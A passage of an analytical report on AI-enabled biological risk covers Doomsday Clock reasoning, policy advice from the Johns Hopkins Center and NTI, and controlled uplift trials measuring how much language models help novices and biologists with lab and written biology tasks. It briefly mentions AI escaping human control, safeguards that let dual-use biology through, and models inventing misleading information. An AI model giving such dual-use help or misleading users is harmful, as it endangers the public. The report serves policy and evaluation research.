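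Some caution is still warranted because the Bulletin depends on donations, alarm attracts readers, and a new Clock record brings attention. In a January 2026 newsletter, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) asked for money with a warning about "rapidly accelerating global threats" and promoted its coverage of catastrophic AI risk, though this doesn't show that fundraising affects the Clock.

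The Bulletin's published reasons for the Clock's setting give a fair picture of how a group of senior scientists thinks AI could worsen older dangers. The setting itself adds no further information about AI. It can't show whether or how much AI has made a pandemic more likely, and the move from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight is not evidence that AI became more dangerous in 2025.

### The magazine and its disagreements

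Besides setting the Clock each year, the Bulletin publishes a magazine and a website. Its *2025 Annual Report* says the website has more than 500,000 readers a month, and 7,500 libraries carry the magazine. The Science and Security Board, which sets the Clock, is also the magazine's editorial advisory board, so its members have some influence over what the Bulletin prints, though they don't have to agree with all of it.

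*Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026), which the Bulletin labeled as opinion, argued for alarm that September. Scientists had recently shown that AI could help produce new viruses, and Steph Guerra wanted a layered system of defense in place before anyone proved that AI-enabled weapons work. The Johns Hopkins Center reasoned similarly when it wanted safety rules while the size of the risk was still unclear. This reasoning makes sense for defenses that would be useful anyway, such as a fast response to outbreaks. Restrictions on research need more evidence, because they hinder scientists even if no attack ever comes.

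The Bulletin has also published doubts about the threat from AI, and one of the more skeptical passages is in a Clock statement. The statement's technology article, *AI and other disruptive technologies to watch* (January 2024), argued that AI can do physical harm only through a device that acts on the physical world, and that if someone connected ChatGPT to a nuclear launch button, the threat to humanity would come from the nuclear weapons and the bad human decision to connect them.

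Some people think this is far too relaxed. Liron Shapira, who interviewed Holz about the 2026 setting, asked why the board does not treat AI that escapes human control as the most urgent danger. The 2024 argument does not fully answer him, because people keep making the connections it depends on. The same article describes a laboratory where robots linked to language models had already made new materials.

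The argument also does not weaken the fear of AI-assisted bioweapons, which the board raised in the same statement. The attacker would do the physical work, so no one would have to give a machine control of anything.

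## How the organizations' standing carried into policy

The Bulletin reaches officials mainly through the public, while the Johns Hopkins Center and NTI also write to them directly. Between February 2024 and May 2025, the Center answered at least eight official requests for advice that touched on AI, including one it answered jointly with other groups. Some of what the Center and NTI asked for later appeared in government documents, but most of the matches are partial, and others had often asked for the same things.

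### Six routes to officials

Reputation probably counts most in testimony, because committees choose their witnesses. In November 2023 Tom Inglesby, the Center's director, testified to a Senate subcommittee about AI in health care and recommended a law requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders. Two years later, Jassi Pannu asked a House subcommittee for such a law.

Anyone can respond to an official consultation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, says more than 70 experts commented on one of its drafts. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security usually begins its responses by mentioning its 25 years of work on biosecurity, which gives officials a reason to read them closely. In the last of the eight responses, about a federal plan for AI research, the Center (2025) wanted the plan to put much more weight on preventing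 biological threats.

Organizations can also submit a response together, as the Center and NTI did in April 2024 with two other groups.

Former officials can make similar arguments with the authority of having held the job. Raj Panjabi worked on biosecurity in the Biden White House and now serves on the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) describes a bird flu alert in 2023, when the national security adviser asked him whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi advised waiting, because his team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would be the sign of an emergency. He wants officials to decide in advance what evidence about AI should trigger which actions. One of his triggers is someone without advanced training using AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgment.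 The story is a good argument for planning ahead, but it doesn't show how close AI is to meeting that trigger.

The 2026 Harvard report by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall and colleagues drew on a larger group of former officials. Its advisers included Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary who went on to lead NTI, and Beth Cameron, who ran NTI's biosecurity program between two periods at the White House. Sherwood-Randall writes that the team modeled the project on the nuclear security work that Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, did in the early 1990s.

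A warning in the press can gain authority from what appears beside it. The Cipher Brief's *Assessing the Dangers of AI and Biosecurity* quotes a former CIA deputy director who called AI-assisted biological weapons "a real and genuine threat," and soon afterward cites a report from the Center. Readers could easily take each as confirming the other. By 2026 reporters had more experts to choose from. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) covered a RAND report that proposed nine measures, including tiered access to sensitive biological data, similar to what the Center had proposed that February. The article also included a caveat from Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, who told Owens that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed."

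The organizations' influence is hardest to trace from outside when they advise AI developers. The Center met with the leading companies in November 2023, and NTI's forum has a member from Google DeepMind. According to Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, Pannu also carried out the safety evaluation of the DNA model Evo 2. Advisers in this position can change a model before its release, but usually no public document shows what the developers would have done without them.

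### The joint response of April 2024

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created to study how biotechnology will affect defense, published an interim report in December 2023 and policy options on AI the next month. Four organizations responded jointly: the Center, NTI's biosecurity team, the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University, and the Federation of American Scientists, which atomic researchers founded after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They described themselves as some of the major civil society groups working on AI and biosecurity policy.

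In *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options*, Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues (2024) asked the commission to prioritize the two pandemic harms the Center had named: the return of extinct viruses and the creation of new agents. The wording is almost identical to advice the Center had sent NIST two months earlier. At least three of the four writers worked at the Center.

They went further than that advice by asking for binding rules. Developers would have to test highly capable models for pandemic-level risks before deploying them. All DNA suppliers would have to screen their customers and orders, and all buyers would have to use suppliers that did. President Biden's order had covered only federally funded research.

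The commission had also proposed a national network of cloud laboratories, which run experiments for customers who send instructions online. The four organizations wanted identity checks and logs of completed experiments in place before the network opened, or at the latest when it did. They did not object to the commission's plan to compare American biotechnology with that of rival countries, but they thought safety policy should depend mainly on the danger to the public.

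The joint response showed the commission that these groups agreed on priorities, which makes advice easier for officials to use. In 2023, NTI had called biological design tools the larger gap, and it now supported the Center's ranking of risks. But a text written mostly at one organization and endorsed by three others is weaker evidence than four separate assessments.

The commission supported DNA screening in its final report, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that works on AI policy. The four groups' joint response may have helped, but the commission had already mentioned the lack of standard screening practices in its interim report.

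### A test of influence

A researcher can distinguish likely influence from coincidence by dating a recommendation and comparing it closely with a later official text on the same subject, noting anything officials left out or added. The researcher can then check whether another source could explain the match.

The test can rule out influence if the official text came first, but it can seldom prove influence, because officials also pick up ideas in meetings that leave no public record. A missing citation doesn't rule out influence. When the Center and NTI answered the consultation on the AI Action Plan in March 2025, both included a notice that allowed the government to reuse their text without attribution.

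### NIST's guidance on misuse

Biden's order directed NIST to write guidelines for testing AI models. In *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) advised the agency on February 2, 2024, to begin with high-consequence biological risks. They put the two pandemic harms ahead of other biological threats, partly because NIST had little time.

NIST published its first draft guidance on misuse in July 2024, without an appendix on biology. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security responded in September with *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), which raised the concern that developers might run dangerous experiments to confirm that a model had revealed something harmful. The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), came out in January with a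 new appendix on chemical and biological misuse.

The appendix gives three example scenarios: the release of a known agent that "could seed an epidemic or pandemic," the release of a chemical or non-contagious biological agent in a crowded place, and the release of an enhanced or new agent of either kind. It says developers should weigh how severe the harm would be, how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do, and how likely it is to help attackers past the steps that stop them. Pandemics are prominent because the appendix singles out contagious agents under severity, but it does not rank the scenarios or tell developers to deal with pandemics first.

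The Center's own assessment was similarly mixed. In *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Hanke, Hopkins and colleagues (2025) thanked NIST for its focus on contagious agents. But they asked again for a warning about extinct pathogens, which was half of the priority the Center had named a year before. They also complained that the document was still mainly about language models. NIST had put specialized biological models outside the scope of the guidance.

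The January appendix matches the Center's September comments more closely. When developers test whether a model could help someone build a dangerous virus, the appendix steers them toward harmless substitutes, such as making a benign virus with similar technical features. Hanke and colleagues welcomed this and asked NIST to discourage the dangerous version more firmly. The timing is consistent with the Center having influenced the appendix, but others could have suggested such an obvious precaution.

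The appendix's content could have come from sources other than the Center. NIST received comments from dozens of other experts. Its drafters built on the federal policy for dual-use research, which the Center also used for its own lists of dangerous abilities. The appendix's notes cite the Department of Homeland Security, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RAND and OpenAI, but not the Center.

The appendix suggests that AI developers and DNA suppliers could use signed certificates to record how someone designed a sequence and what it is for, and a note there cites an NTI paper on safeguards for design tools. This is the clearest sign of either organization's influence on the document, and it concerns a small technical point. Two years later, NTI had a prototype of such a record.

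The Center may also have had influence that the notes do not show. It belonged to a consortium of outside organizations that advised the AI Safety Institute, and in its March 2025 response on the AI Action Plan, it credited the consortium with producing the biology appendix. The Center therefore very likely contributed something. Its February 2024 advice alone cannot account for much, because NIST's first draft came out five months later without the appendix.

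Even a perfect match would have had limited effect because the guidelines were voluntary and still in draft. President Trump also revoked the executive order behind them in the same month the second draft appeared.

### The AI Action Plan

In February 2025, the new administration asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. The Center submitted *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment* (Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby, 2025), and NTI submitted *Public Comment* (Carter and Teran). The White House released the plan on July 23, according to a hearing document from the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026). The table compares the two responses with the plan's provisions on biosecurity.

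| Subject | The Center, March 2025 | NTI, March 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Keep the 2024 federal framework and extend its deadline | Strengthen the framework and update it every two years | Make institutions with federal research money use suppliers that screen, and enforce the rule |
| Sharing data on customers | No request | No request | Help suppliers share data to catch malicious customers |
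| Government testing of AI | Keep the AI Safety Institute or an equivalent, and test first for mass-casualty risks | Give the institute a larger role and bring in biologists | Have the institute's successor test models with security agencies and research institutions |
| Biological AI models | Extend guidance on dual-use research to work done on computers | Fund research on safeguards | No specific safeguards in the biosecurity section |

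The plan kept DNA screening and a government body that tests AI models, the two things both organizations most wanted to save. On screening, it was stricter than what they had asked for in March. The Center had asked the administration to preserve the 2024 framework, which let suppliers vouch for their own compliance, but the plan called for enforcement. However, the plan covered only institutions with federal money, while the joint response of 2024 had asked for every supplier and buyer to follow the rules.

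Trump had signed an executive order on biological research in May, between the consultation and the plan. In the Center's guide to the plan, Hopkins calls the screening provision one of the Center's main recommendations but acknowledges that the provision's funding and enforcement parts mirror the May order. That order had renewed a provision of Biden's. The March responses came early enough to have influenced the May order, but no public document shows that they did.

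The idea was also much older than the consultation; Carter and Teran point out that the government first issued guidance on screening in 2010. In 2025, groups other than the Center and NTI were asking for similar things. EBRC's *Response to NITRD NCO RFI* (2025), from a consortium of engineering biologists, warned about AI in biology without guardrails. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) criticized the reliance on suppliers' own word and proposed independent checks, though it appeared in July, too late to have influenced the May order.

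The provision on sharing customer data is meant to stop people from ordering pieces of a dangerous sequence from several companies. According to Hopkins, the Center recommended such sharing, but for the separate update of the screening framework. The plan omits the Center's request to test first for pandemic-level risks, so Hopkins urged officials to adopt that priority when carrying out the plan.

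The two organizations most likely helped an existing policy survive a change of government, a smaller achievement than originating it. Besides arguing for the policy, the Center ran a website that explained the 2024 framework to suppliers and customers, and it kept the list of companies that said they complied. In March 2025 it reported that many people were asking whether the framework still applied, and it suspected that this uncertainty had slowed new sign-ups.

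The policy has since stalled. The May 2025 order gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether the office had done so.

### The proposals of 2026

A law on screening would not depend on the White House in the same way. The Center had recommended one since at least July 2023, according to the joint response. In January 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation published a brief that supported a new bill and listed earlier support for screening. Five Republicans and five Democrats in the House, led by Julia Brownley, had urged the White House to make screening mandatory. The biotechnology commission, the AI Action Plan, a White House memo on research priorities and the conservative America First Agenda had all included screening, and the European Commission had included it in a biotechnology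 measure.

Screening has too many supporters for anyone to credit the idea to one organization. The biosecurity groups, the DNA industry and several government bodies all helped make it respectable to both parties. But this support has not produced a law. In October 2026 Panjabi wrote that a bipartisan Senate bill on screening had not advanced since January.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues list, in an appendix of about 15 pages, other legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI for Congress to consider. Meanwhile, the White House has chosen a voluntary approach to the AI companies. On October 6, Trump and the heads of several large companies signed an accord that covers biosecurity among other risks. It calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. Panjabi objects that it leaves the companies largely free to choose the safeguards and to decide when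 a risk is serious enough to act on. The joint response had called for mandatory testing two and a half years earlier.

### Shared funders

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, supported the Center, NTI's 2018 biosecurity initiative and Jonas Sandbrink. It also supported much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI. Sentinel Bio funded both NTI's managed-access framework and the Epoch AI research that NTI cites to support the framework.

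Both organizations were working on catastrophic biological risks before they had AI programs, and the Center received more than $40 million from Open Philanthropy before ChatGPT existed, so these grants are not evidence that a funder chose anyone's conclusions. A foundation can still affect a debate by paying for staff who have time to answer eight consultations in sixteen months, which a lone academic with doubts about the risk would struggle to do.

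The overlap matters most when someone treats agreement as evidence. If NTI, the Center and a researcher with the same funder reach similar views, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected experts. Officials may not have known about the overlap, because neither the Center nor NTI named its funders in its response on the Action Plan.

### Dependence on AI developers

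Judging this danger requires knowing both what a would-be attacker has to do and what an AI model can help with. The organizations had long experience with the first question, but they often relied on AI developers to answer the second.

In the February 2024 advice to NIST, Pannu and colleagues acknowledged that existing chatbots might not help people plan biological attacks, citing studies by OpenAI and RAND. A year later, in the response on the Action Plan, Hopkins and colleagues said that the leading models could not yet lead to high-consequence biological harm. They wanted the government to prepare anyway, partly because AI companies widely expected the models to keep improving. Anita Cicero answered a skeptic in August 2024 by saying that "we need to listen to the AI developers" about the next generation of models.

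The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) lists three kinds of biological model that deserve scrutiny. The first is a model with dangerous abilities "based on developer claims." Under this proposed rule, a developer that makes no such claims about its model might avoid scrutiny.

The other two kinds, models trained on highly sensitive data and models trained with a large amount of computing power, are easier to check. In December, the Center set the computing threshold at 10²³ operations, as Biden's order had, instead of the 10²⁶ it had suggested in *Science* that August. Evo 2 took about 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so only the December threshold would have covered it.

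This leaves the warnings open to a charge of circularity. A company predicts that its models will soon be powerful enough to be dangerous. A biosecurity group cites the prediction, officials cite the group, and the company can then point to the officials' concern as a sign of how powerful its models are. Someone who hears the warning from all three may think they each confirmed it, even though the group and the officials only repeated the company's prediction.

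The charge is fair for forecasts but weaker for claims about what models could do at the time. The OpenAI study that the Center cited in 2024 was reassuring. The Axios article that included Cicero's remark also reported that experts from OpenAI and RAND were saying existing language models did not raise the risk. The Center accepted that judgment but disagreed with the skeptics about what would come next. Companies know more than outsiders about their unreleased models, but their predictions need more checking than their test results do.

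The organizations can reply that they brought knowledge the companies lacked. Carter and Teran told the White House that AI firms lacked expertise in virology and molecular biology. The firms seem to have agreed, since they repeatedly told the Center that they wanted the government to specify which biological risks to test for. Biologists and public health experts chose to put pandemics ahead of anthrax, and that choice does not rest on any company's forecast. Pannu's work on Evo 2 supports the organizations' reply even more strongly, because in that work a biosecurity expert examined a model directly.

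The organizations can also point out that they often asked for rules the companies might not want. The joint response called for mandatory tests, and in 2023 the Center wanted the government to block untested models. A group that only wanted to please developers would probably not have asked for such rules. But these requests are better evidence of the groups' motives than of their accuracy, since the Center could be sincere and still be wrong about how fast the models will improve.

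This part of the reply is also stronger for 2023 and 2024 than for later years. In March 2025 the Center advised the Trump administration to avoid "excessive regulations," and argued that outside testing would build trust in American AI and help it sell. NTI noted that the AI Safety Institute did not set regulatory requirements. This approach was probably sensible with an administration that disliked regulation, but it meant that the two organizations were asking less of the companies while the companies' own forecasts were still an important part of the case.

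This dependence on AI companies for facts continued in late 2026. Panjabi's article draws on Anthropic's disclosure of five cases in which people misused its models for biology, and the company was the main source of facts about them. One case involved a researcher studying how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals. Panjabi thinks the important question is what the model could and could not help that person do. He wants independent evaluators to test models before release so that the public does not have to rely on voluntary disclosures.

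## What trials of language models in biology have found

How much AI could help an attacker depends partly on how much it helps anyone do biology. Researchers measure this by giving some people a language model and others only the internet, then comparing what the two groups can do. Beginners using mid-2025 models answered difficult biology questions much better than beginners without AI. But in the only large laboratory trial, which used models of the same generation, beginners with AI finished the work no more often than those without it.

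### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial needs a comparison group because a beginner who completes a task with a chatbot may have learned much of what they needed from online videos and textbooks. Researchers divide the participants into two groups, one with AI and one without, preferably at random so that neither is likely to start with much more talent or experience. Both groups get the same task and the same amount of time. In the best trials, the people who judge the results don't know who had AI.

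Researchers express the difference between groups in several ways. Suppose that 10 out of 100 people succeed with the internet alone and 15 out of 100 succeed with AI. The gain is 5 percentage points, and the success rate is 1.5 times as high. Researchers also use the odds ratio, which divides the odds of success with AI (15 to 85) by the odds without it (10 to 90) and is about 1.6 here. The odds ratio is always further from 1 than the ratio of success rates, and the gap grows as success becomes more common.

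The choice of task matters even more. A written test measures knowledge and reasoning, and a participant can pass it by copying a good answer from the model. A written plan covers more of the work, but judges have to guess whether it would succeed. In a laboratory, the participant also has to carry out the advice, and cells die if the technique is poor. Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, so most of the evidence comes from written tests and plans.

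### The first studies

In 2023 Kevin Esvelt and colleagues described an MIT class exercise in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named possible pathogens and gave general advice on obtaining them. The exercise attracted a lot of attention, but it could not measure uplift because no group tried the same task with a search engine and nobody tested whether the advice would have worked.

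RAND and OpenAI both published studies with comparison groups in January 2024. RAND asked small teams to plan a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Plans made with one model scored slightly lower than those of the internet-only teams, and plans made with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. All the plans had serious flaws. The teams used public versions of the models, which often refused to help, so the results partly reflect the models' safeguards.

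OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, using a research version of GPT-4 to reduce refusals. With AI, the biologists' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and the students' answers scored 0.25 points higher. Neither gain was statistically significant. The RAND and OpenAI studies were both small enough to miss a moderate effect, and the models they tested are now very old.

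### Test scores above the experts'

Models soon began to outscore specialists on written tests. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and others released in April 2025. It asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of the virologists who took it, even though each answered questions in their own specialty.

The virologists averaged only about 22 percent, but the scoring is strict. To get credit for a question, a person has to pick out all the true statements from a list and none of the false ones. The experts could look things up, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask colleagues.

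AI companies had relied on tests like this for reassurance, since a model that did worse than experts was arguably unlikely to give dangerous help. A researcher who worked on the laboratory trial described below, writing for the AI evaluation organization METR (2026), points out that this argument no longer works now that models outscore experts on most of the tests. But a high score doesn't prove that a model is likely to give dangerous help. Experts wrote the questions in technical language and included the relevant details, while a beginner in a laboratory may not know which details matter or notice when an answer is wrong.

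### The Los Alamos pilot

The first hands-on trials were very small. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. All had internet access, and some also had OpenAI's o1 model. They had to make harmless bacteria produce a particular small protein and have the result confirmed.

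The AI group did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. A trial this small can detect only a very large effect. Even if four out of five people succeeded with AI and only one out of five without it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favor about one time in ten, which is above the usual threshold of one in twenty. The pilot was useful mainly as practice for running larger trials.

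### Active Site's trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran a much larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

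The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from a genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The other two were handling small amounts of liquid, as a warm-up, and measuring RNA.

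The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. Participants had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Hong and colleagues' main measure, which they registered in advance, was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) did so. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to the AI group about three times in four.

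| Task | Success with AI | Success with internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
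| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The closest was growing cells, with a P value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7 percent of those with AI succeeded at that task, against 62.5 percent of those without, and this difference was statistically significant. However, Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, which makes it more likely that one result will appear significant by luck. People with AI also got cells to grow about six days sooner on average. This is the best evidence in the trial that AI helped with hands-on work.

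The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who never starts a task also misses all its later steps, so an early lead tends to persist. The count does suggest that AI helped people get started.

### What nine completions can rule out

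Only nine people finished all the core tasks, and two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead, 7.8 percent to 6.6 percent. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial assuming that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would finish. They calculate that, at the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

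The trial therefore can't show that AI had no effect, but it does put an upper limit on how many more people AI is likely to have helped finish. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. This excludes both the gain of about 22 points that the researchers had planned for and the 10-point gain that Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, used in the 2025 estimate of epidemic risk. That estimate, however, was about science and engineering graduates attempting a complex virus.

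The same data are much less informative about AI's relative effect. They are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6 times, because a large relative change can amount to very few people when hardly anyone succeeds.

### The pooled estimate of 1.4

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. It uses results from tasks that many people completed to improve the estimates for tasks that few did, and it accounts for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95 percent chance of being in that range if the model is right. Under the same model, the probability that AI helps at all is about 86 percent.

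The interval for the trial's main result also ends at 2.62, but it starts at 0.24 and comes from a different calculation. For the three core tasks together, the pooled model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 for the average novice, which is the interval for the core tasks, not for the estimate of 1.4.

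The pooled estimate makes a modest benefit more likely than no benefit, and a fourfold benefit very unlikely. It is weaker evidence than the main result in one respect, because the researchers decided on this analysis after seeing how few people finished. Much of its information also comes from the two tasks that most people completed. The trial has the least data on the hardest steps, which mostly determine an attacker's chances.

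### What the forecasters expected

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters," people with strong records of prediction, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish the core tasks.

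The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30 and 40 percent. They overestimated how well beginners would do even without AI, which is surprising because laboratory scientists often stress how difficult their work is. Perhaps experts forget how hard the basics were to learn. Only 17 virologists gave forecasts, so the comparison with other forecasters is rough.

Forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Most evidently thought a beginner's laboratory skill was only a small part of the risk.

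### Bad advice and weak prompting

One possible reason why models that outscore virologists helped beginners so little is that the models gave bad advice. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues examined the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set before joining them in the laboratory. Choosing the pieces is a computational task, so AI should have been good at it.

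The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct materials. Only 12 completed the task, which suggested that clumsy laboratory work had stopped the rest. But many of the 56 had also requested extra materials and, according to their notebooks, often used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 41 percent.

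That figure is probably too high for beginners in general, because people who choose the right pieces may also be more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues expect future trials to find more uplift, because models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Their expectation is reasonable for this task, but only a new trial could show how much greater the uplift would be.

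The participants may also have used the models badly. About 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of an experiment can help a model identify what went wrong. All participants had four hours of training in using language models, which may not have been enough. But people who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what a technique should look like.

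Conditions in the trial were also easier than those an attacker would face in some ways and harder in others. The participants didn't have to buy equipment, obtain materials, hide their work or combine the separate tasks into one project. The virus they made is generally considered easier to produce than influenza. But they had only 156 hours in the laboratory and could not study at home or ask anyone for help. According to METR's post, nobody yet knows whether trials like this one overstate or understate the effect of AI in the real world.

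The trial's funders included Sentinel Bio, which also paid for NTI's work on managed access, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies. Each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. Sentinel Bio funds work to reduce biological risks, so it would not be expected to encourage a finding of little uplift. AI companies might welcome that finding more. The researchers registered their main measure in advance and published their code, which leaves much less room for either funder's interests to affect the result.

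### Much larger gains on a computer

The strongest evidence that AI helps beginners comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, mostly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, gave beginners eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for some problems. Beginners with AI did better on seven of the eight sets.

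Zhang and colleagues say that beginners with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than those without it, with a 95 percent interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was just over 17 percent with AI and about 5 percent without it, a ratio of about three and a half. That is still a very large gain, far larger than any in the laboratory trial.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored about 5 percent with the internet alone and 28 percent with AI. Experts with only the internet scored 22 percent. Beginners with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that both groups took. These results do not show that beginners with AI know more than virologists, because the experts had at most half an hour per question and no AI. Experts with the same AI might have scored higher than both groups.

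The language models often scored higher alone than when beginners used them. On a test of molecular biology, the models scored about 49 percent alone, while beginners with AI scored 25 percent. Many participants would have done better by copying the models' answers. That isn't possible in laboratory work, which is probably one of the main reasons the two studies found such different effects. The choice of models can't explain the difference, because both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 models.

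AI helped with all but one set of problems. In that set, participants had to design a virology experiment, and the researchers gave all of them the key scientific paper. Beginners scored 58 percent without AI and 53 percent with it, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed the need to search for information, where AI would have helped most. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so the result is less reliable than the others.

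The study has other limits. Only ten people answered the written questions, each using AI for some tasks and not for others. They produced many answers, but these reflect the habits of a small group. Another 47 people did the coding problems. Some participants also had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them, which most beginners lack.

Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6 percent of participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. They concluded that the safeguards barely reduced misuse. That may be too strong, because the participants were answering test questions, not asking for help with an attack. The finding does show that the safeguards of the time let through a lot of advanced biology, some of it dual-use.

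### Trials with trained biologists

AI may help people with training more than it helps beginners. Trained people can ask better questions and are more likely to recognize bad advice. There was a hint of this in OpenAI's 2024 study, where biologists gained more from AI than students did.

Anthropic has run several trials of its own and reports them in its system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. In 2025 it found that beginners wrote noticeably better plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they used Claude Opus 4. This was one reason the company released that model under stricter safeguards. In a later trial of Claude Opus 4.5, people with doctorates in biology scored 1.97 times as high on a written exercise about reconstructing a virus when they used the model as when they used the internet alone.

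The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes further expert trials with 33 participants. Biologists with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with the internet alone, a statistically significant difference. But the graders did not consider even the best plan fully workable. These results are stronger than those of RAND and OpenAI in 2024, which suggests that the models have become much more useful for planning. However, the results come from the company that makes the models, and they measure only written work.

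AI does not help experts with every task. In 2025 Esvelt asked biologists with graduate training to predict the consequences of mirror bacteria, a subject they did not know. Those who used language models did slightly worse, partly because the models invented information that misled them, though the difference was not statistically significant. Training in one part of biology may not protect people from bad advice in another.

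No one appears to have published a controlled trial of whether AI helps trained biologists in a wet lab. This is the most important gap in the evidence, and it will be hard to fill. According to METR's post, expert teams are harder to recruit than beginners, and success is harder to define when the work is new research rather than an established procedure. Trials of dual-use research would also need much closer oversight.

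### Evidence on newer models

No large laboratory trial of the models released in 2026 seems to have appeared either. Most of the newer evidence comes from tests of AI working alone. In December 2025, OpenAI reported on a project with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio in which GPT-5 proposed improvements to a common laboratory procedure over several rounds of real experiments. The project showed that a model can give useful ideas to people who already run a laboratory, but it did not measure what anyone could do without the model.

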